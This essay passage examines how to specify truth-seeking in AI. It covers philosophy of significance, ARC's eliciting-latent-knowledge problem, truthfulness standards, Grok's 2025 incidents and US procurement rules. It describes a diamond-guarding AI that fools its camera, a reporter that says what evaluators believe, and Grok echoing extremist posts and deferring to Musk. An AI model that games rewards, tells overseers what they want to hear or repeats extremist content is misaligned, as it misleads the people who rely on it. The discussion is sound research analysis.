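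Grimm also points out a difficulty for Alston and Goldman. If the patient counts the dust carelessly, the patient's belief about the total is unjustified, even though the subject interests nobody. So interest can't fully explain what makes a belief good or bad as a belief. A designer might do better to score how well the evidence supports an answer separately from whether the question was worth asking.

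In "Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology" (2018), Jane Friedman gives interests a larger role, starting from Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with trivialities. Many epistemologists hold that good enough evidence for a claim always makes it permissible to believe it. But people have excellent evidence for endless trivialities, so if Harman's advice is a real rule for good thinking, evidence alone doesn't make a belief permissible, and what a person may believe depends partly on what interests them.

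One can object that avoiding clutter is a practical matter. Harman's advice relies on people's limited time and memory. A computer could store half a million distances between grains of sand without crowding out anything else, so it would need some other reason not to collect them.

### Loving truth without maximising it

Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, denies that significance is a further value separate from truth. Someone who would rather learn a deep fact about the universe than the number of spoons in a kitchen cupboard shows that they care about truth. Pritchard compares inquiry to making a map. A map that records one small corner of a region in enormous detail is worse than one that sketches the main contours of the whole. Significance in this sense differs from usefulness, since knowing the number of spoons could win somebody a pub quiz without telling them much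 about reality.

That is a good answer to the objection that anyone who values truth should memorise telephone directories, but it is less help to a designer, who has to put a number on each truth. As Pritchard notes, people make physical, political and topographical maps of the same region, and they can reasonably disagree about what is important. A hiker needs the footpaths, while a tax inspector needs the property boundaries. The designer has to know who will use the map before deciding which contours are the main ones.

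Pritchard also argues that truth can be valuable for its own sake, as friendship is, and that someone who pursued truth obsessively would miss other things that are valuable for their own sake. A person who values friendship doesn't try to have as many friends as possible. Someone who values truth in this way avoids the perverse optima because they aren't maximising anything.

### Is curiosity as hard to specify as values?

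Some critics of Musk's plan argue that specifying human curiosity is as hard as specifying human values. People are curious about some truths and bored by others, and their tastes differ. To build an AI with human curiosity, a developer would have to reconcile these tastes, turn the result into a training objective, and make sure that the trained AI adopted it. Giving an AI human values involves the same steps, applied to people's preferences about outcomes instead of truths.

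The comparison shows that the two problems have the same steps, but not that the steps are equally hard. Choosing a restaurant for ten friends and writing a constitution for ten nations both involve reconciling preferences, writing down the result and getting people to follow it, but each step is much harder for the constitution.

Computer scientists show that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that a solution to the first would also solve the second. A solution to the curiosity problem would not solve the values problem, because a perfect account of what people find interesting would include wars, murders and family feuds without showing that people would rather avoid them. The critics make this point themselves when they say that an AI with perfectly human curiosity would still be dangerous. The curiosity problem may therefore be the easier of the two.

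Some evidence suggests that we can roughly specify which truths matter, at least in a narrow field. Gangloff's best measure of what is interesting in mathematics agreed with experts' choices about four times in five. People may also need to compromise less over what knowledge they want than over what outcomes they want, since a library can have books on both dinosaurs and medieval history, but a country can't both go to war and stay at peace.

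The critics may still be right in practice about a powerful maximiser. Such an agent would search for whatever scored highest, including options very unlike any that people had rated, so a measure that is right four times in five could still lead it to a terrible outcome. It would also need to know which ways of finding things out are unacceptable, and a designer who tried to list those would be writing down a good part of human morality.

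### What the model knows and what the marker believes

Even if everybody agreed on which questions matter, somebody would have to mark the answers. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Alexander gives the example of a language model that is asked what happens when a mirror breaks and answers "seven years of bad luck", because that is how such sentences often end in its training text. Trainers can mark this answer as wrong and a sensible one as right. After many such examples, the model may have learnt either to tell the truth or to say what the trainers believe.

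If the trainers make mistakes, a model scores higher by telling them what they believe than by telling the truth. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers and get 10 wrong. A model that always tells the truth agrees with 990 of the marks, while one that predicts the trainers' beliefs agrees with all 1,000. The reward is then at fault. If the trainers make no mistakes, the two models score the same and the reward is not at fault, but training could produce either one.

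The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, calls the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to understand. People reward the AI whenever the camera shows the diamond in its place, so a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens earns the same reward. ARC therefore considers training a "reporter", a second output with access to everything the guard knows, to answer questions about that knowledge. Developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which puts the guard's knowledge into human terms, but training may instead produce a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

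In one of three ARC repair proposals that Alexander describes, a skilled operator stages thefts that fool ordinary viewers, then marks the reporter's answers according to what really happened. This catches a reporter that simulates the viewers, but not one that simulates the operator, who would miss tricks that only a more intelligent AI could invent.

Another fix is to favour simple reporters. The guard has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating its conclusion should be simpler than simulating a human mind. But if the guard represents the room atom by atom, translation could be more complicated.

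ARC's third idea is to test the reporter on a guard that thinks in a completely different way. If an interpreter of Chinese is given a recording in Klingon and translates it just as fluently, the interpreter is probably making things up. A human simulator would similarly keep answering as if nothing had changed.

ARC discussed about a dozen repairs and found none entirely satisfactory. Its objections deliberately concern worst cases, so they show that no known repair is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

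Faithful translation also doesn't help when the model is wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right. If it believes the Pope, it can honestly answer no. A truth-seeking chatbot would weigh the Pope's authority against the astronomical observations and might change its mind.

Because "truth" is hard to define for such purposes, the study instead looks for seven failures, including confirmation bias, repeating common wisdom and making claims too vague to test. It found promising measures for six. Training a model to do better on one measure was useless or harmful in about half of the tests on a different measure or kind of question. Across different prompts, a model's accuracy in forecasting events also did not correlate with its accuracy in judging academic papers. The researchers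 call the study preliminary, but it gives little support to the idea that truth-seeking is a single trait that developers can increase.

The study's checks also involve human judges. One measure scores a model's consistency by how well another model can predict its answers to some questions from its answers to others. The researchers validated this measure partly by comparing it with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Agreement with those votes may mean that the measure tracks truth, or only that it tracks what voters like.

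Forecasting is an exception because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Training on the Brier score improved the model's calibration and its ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Most questions in history or philosophy will never have an outcome to check answers against.

### Outside judges

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose new institutions to judge AI statements. They call an AI honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. They prefer a truthfulness standard, partly because enforcing it doesn't require finding out what an AI believes. Requiring only honesty would also reward developers for building AIs that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods.

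No AI can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would test AI systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements. The standard could become stricter as AI improved.

The standard proposed by Evans and colleagues would apply to what an AI states, not to the effects of its statements, because tracing harm is slow and expensive. This creates a loophole. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the government insures all investment funds, and a sales program truthfully says that one fund has returned 9% a year. The customer now believes that the 9% return is insured. Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would find the statement misleading, but this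 only helps customers who think to ask.

Ignoring the effects of errors can also distort the penalties for them. Suppose a gross error and a subtle one do the same expected harm, because readers notice the gross one more often. The AI is equally likely to make either, and it can halve the chance of one only by doubling the chance of the other. If the penalty for the gross error is four times as high, the AI minimises its expected penalty by halving the chance of gross errors and doubling the chance of subtle ones. This raises the total expected harm by 25%.

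The most serious dispute is over who would control the judges. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that official views of the truth could become fixed. They suggest that judges rule only on egregious falsehoods and not be tied closely to precedent, and that AIs be allowed to propose unconventional theories. Critics think capture is the most likely outcome, because anyone with power would value control over what AIs may assert. They add that even independent judges would hesitate to defend a truth that nearly everybody hated. In 1616, theologians advising the Roman Inquisition judged heliocentrism foolish and absurd.

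I think a narrow standard is still defensible. Courts already decide whether people have committed perjury or fraud without deciding every question in science. But a standard that covers only clear falsehoods would let an AI mislead in subtler ways, and each extension to cover those would give the judges more discretion.

### Grok's instructions

xAI has tried to make Grok truth-seeking partly through instructions that the program receives before each conversation. By July 2025, these told Grok not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, take this as confirmation that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires.

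xAI's own explanation was narrower. In a public apology on 12 July, the company blamed a code change that had been live for about 16 hours and had brought old instructions back into use. They told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts. On that account, a wish to engage users overrode the concern for accuracy. Musk similarly said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", but also complained that the trouble went deeper than the instructions, into the underlying model.

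The next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for its maker's. The company then instructed the model not to rely on the stated views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This behaviour resembles ARC's human simulator, which outputs what its evaluator believes, though nobody has shown that training rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk.

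Instructions can improve accuracy somewhat. In the study of seven failures, the average Brier loss on forecasts ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts. The gap between the best and worst prompts was about 30% of the gap between the best and worst models, which differed roughly a hundredfold in size. But a model instructed to make only well-substantiated claims must still judge what counts as substantiation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Musk's longer-term plan was to train new versions on data without the material he thought had contaminated the old ones, which would move that judgement to whoever selects the data.

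Grok's record remained in dispute in 2026. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) reports that a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained to the US government that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. Their examples included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok adds that xAI published no safety documentation when it first released Grok 4. A later document acknowledged deception, flattery and political bias but gave little detail about remedies, and the Grok 4.1 document didn't mention bias. In March 2026, Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users.

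### "Truth-seeking" in government contracts

The legal definition cited in those complaints comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is missing or conflicting.

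Despite the name, this requires no seeking, since a model can comply fully by answering users' questions and investigating nothing else. Those questions determine which truths matter, so the order avoids the regress about importance. But it sets no test of what is true and names no body to decide. It also doesn't state how uncertain a model must be before it has to say so. Kalai and colleagues wanted test designers to fill this same gap with an explicit threshold.

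The neutrality principle forbids manipulating answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's introduction counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. But whether unconscious bias affects hiring is at least partly an empirical question. If a model's answer included evidence that it does, officials might disagree about whether the answer was truthful or ideological.

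The White House's Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for more, such as the results of tests comparing how the model answers matched political questions. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract, and under the order it then pays for removing the system.

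In practice, vendors do most of the judging. Hickok objects that they evaluate their own models and that users' complaints can go to the vendor instead of the government. Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That claim is too strong, since a model can search for and compare sources, but its overstatement doesn't weaken the case for independent tests. The memo requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. xAI's 18-month agreement dates from September 2025, so it could run on its old terms until about March 2027.

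Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, drafted its own AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections, including to the clause's "unbiased AI principles". Ahead of formal rulemaking, GSA issued AI contract language that took account of some public comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says agencies could use it immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as its effective date. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance supporting the two principles (Harper,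 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Where the regress can stop

A designer can end the regress about importance by fixing a list of questions. The federal definition does this by letting users choose the questions. An agent scored only on the list gains nothing from sand, static or encrypted boxes, unless somebody asks about them. But it also gets no credit for discoveries that nobody thought to ask for. Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for an antibiotic when he noticed that mould had killed bacteria in a dish, and an agent with a fixed list would have had no reason to investigate. A list also doesn't limit how the agent gets its answers, and someone still has to judge whether they are correct.

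Another option is to value knowledge only as a means to other goals. Decision theorists have an exact measure for this:

value of information = expected result of the best action chosen after learning the answer − expected result of the best action chosen without it

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 60% chance of a wet year. Rice earns 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while millet earns 50 either way. Without a forecast, the farmer plants rice and expects to earn 60. With a perfect forecast, he or she plants rice in wet years and millet in dry ones and expects to earn 80, so the forecast is worth 20. Knowing the distance between two grains of sand is worth nothing, because no choice depends on it. The measure also gives the correct result for the table of random digits, which is valuable only when somebody needs the digits to open an archive.

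The drawback is that the designer has to specify the other goals, and errors in them also distort which knowledge the agent values. If the agent cares only about the farmer's income, it will value a neighbour's secrets as highly as an equally useful weather forecast, and it will tell the farmer the truth only when that helps increase the income. This approach also gives no value to truths that people want purely out of curiosity. Grimm quotes Goldman's example of the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, which fascinates people although knowing it would make no material difference to their lives.

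The remaining option is to follow Pritchard and treat truth as one good among several, which an agent pursues to a limited extent instead of maximising. The limit has to apply to effort as well as to the score, for example by giving the agent a fixed budget of time, money and computing power, after which it stops. If only the score is limited, an agent that can earn at most 100 points for 100 correct answers may go on checking them forever, because each check makes full marks slightly more likely. The robot with the cauldron kept adding water for the same reason.

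Limiting the agent's budget would make mistakes in the other choices much less harmful. An agent that fills its quota with facts about sand wastes only that budget, and people can change its instructions before giving it another. But a limited agent will also stop short of some discoveries, perhaps including a cure it would have found with a slightly larger budget. Somebody has to set the budget and decide how much truth is worth compared with privacy, safety or friendship, and Pritchard offers no formula for that. A developer who expects a rival to set a higher limit will be tempted to raise its own.
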